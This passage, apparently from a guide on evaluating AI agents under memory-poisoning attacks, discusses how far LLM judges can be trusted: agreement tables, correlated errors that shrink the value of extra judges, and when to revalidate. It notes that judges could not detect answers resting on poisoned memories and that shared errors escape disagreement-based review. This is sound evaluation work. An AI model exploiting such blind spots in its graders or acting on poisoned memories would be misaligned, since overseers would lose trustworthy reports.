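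| Judge on the second marking | Agreement with the original labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini again | 95.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 83.6% | 0.67 |

With evenly split labels, 95.8% agreement should give a kappa of 0.92, so one of the two figures in the first row is probably wrong. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on about 25 answers even at temperature zero, and all four judges agreed on only 75% of the answers. The answers that received different verdicts would be good ones for a person to review.

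But the original labels came from GPT-4o mini, not from people, so the table measures consistency rather than accuracy. The judges also saw only the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, so they could not have told which memory the agent had used or noticed when a correct answer was based on a poisoned memory.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

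k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If a team sends people only the runs on which its judges disagree, it will never find errors of this kind. The human sample has to include unanimous verdicts too.

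*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained even when the judges differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes results seem more certain than they are. In samples of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, against 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

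In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three or four judges was not significantly better than the best single judge's score on any of seven datasets. That comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the researchers chose that judge using the same data. Even so, a team with a limited budget will probably gain more from another hundred human labels than from a fourth judge.

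### When to repeat the check

If only the judge or its prompt changes, the team can test the new version on runs it has already labeled, with no new human labeling. This works only if those runs include a random sample of all runs, weighted where needed, because the team can't use a set chosen from the old judge's flags to find what the new judge misses elsewhere. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team should record the date and version of every judge run and repeat the check from time to time.

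A new agent, memory system, attack or defense changes the text that the judge reads, so validating the judge again requires new runs and new labels. A small sample is enough to detect a large change. Suppose a new memory system raises the judge's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 16.5%, as retrieved memory did for the office assistant. Among 100 runs that people have labeled safe, the judge would then have about a 97% chance of flagging ten or more. If the rate had stayed at 4.5%, the chance would be less than 2%.
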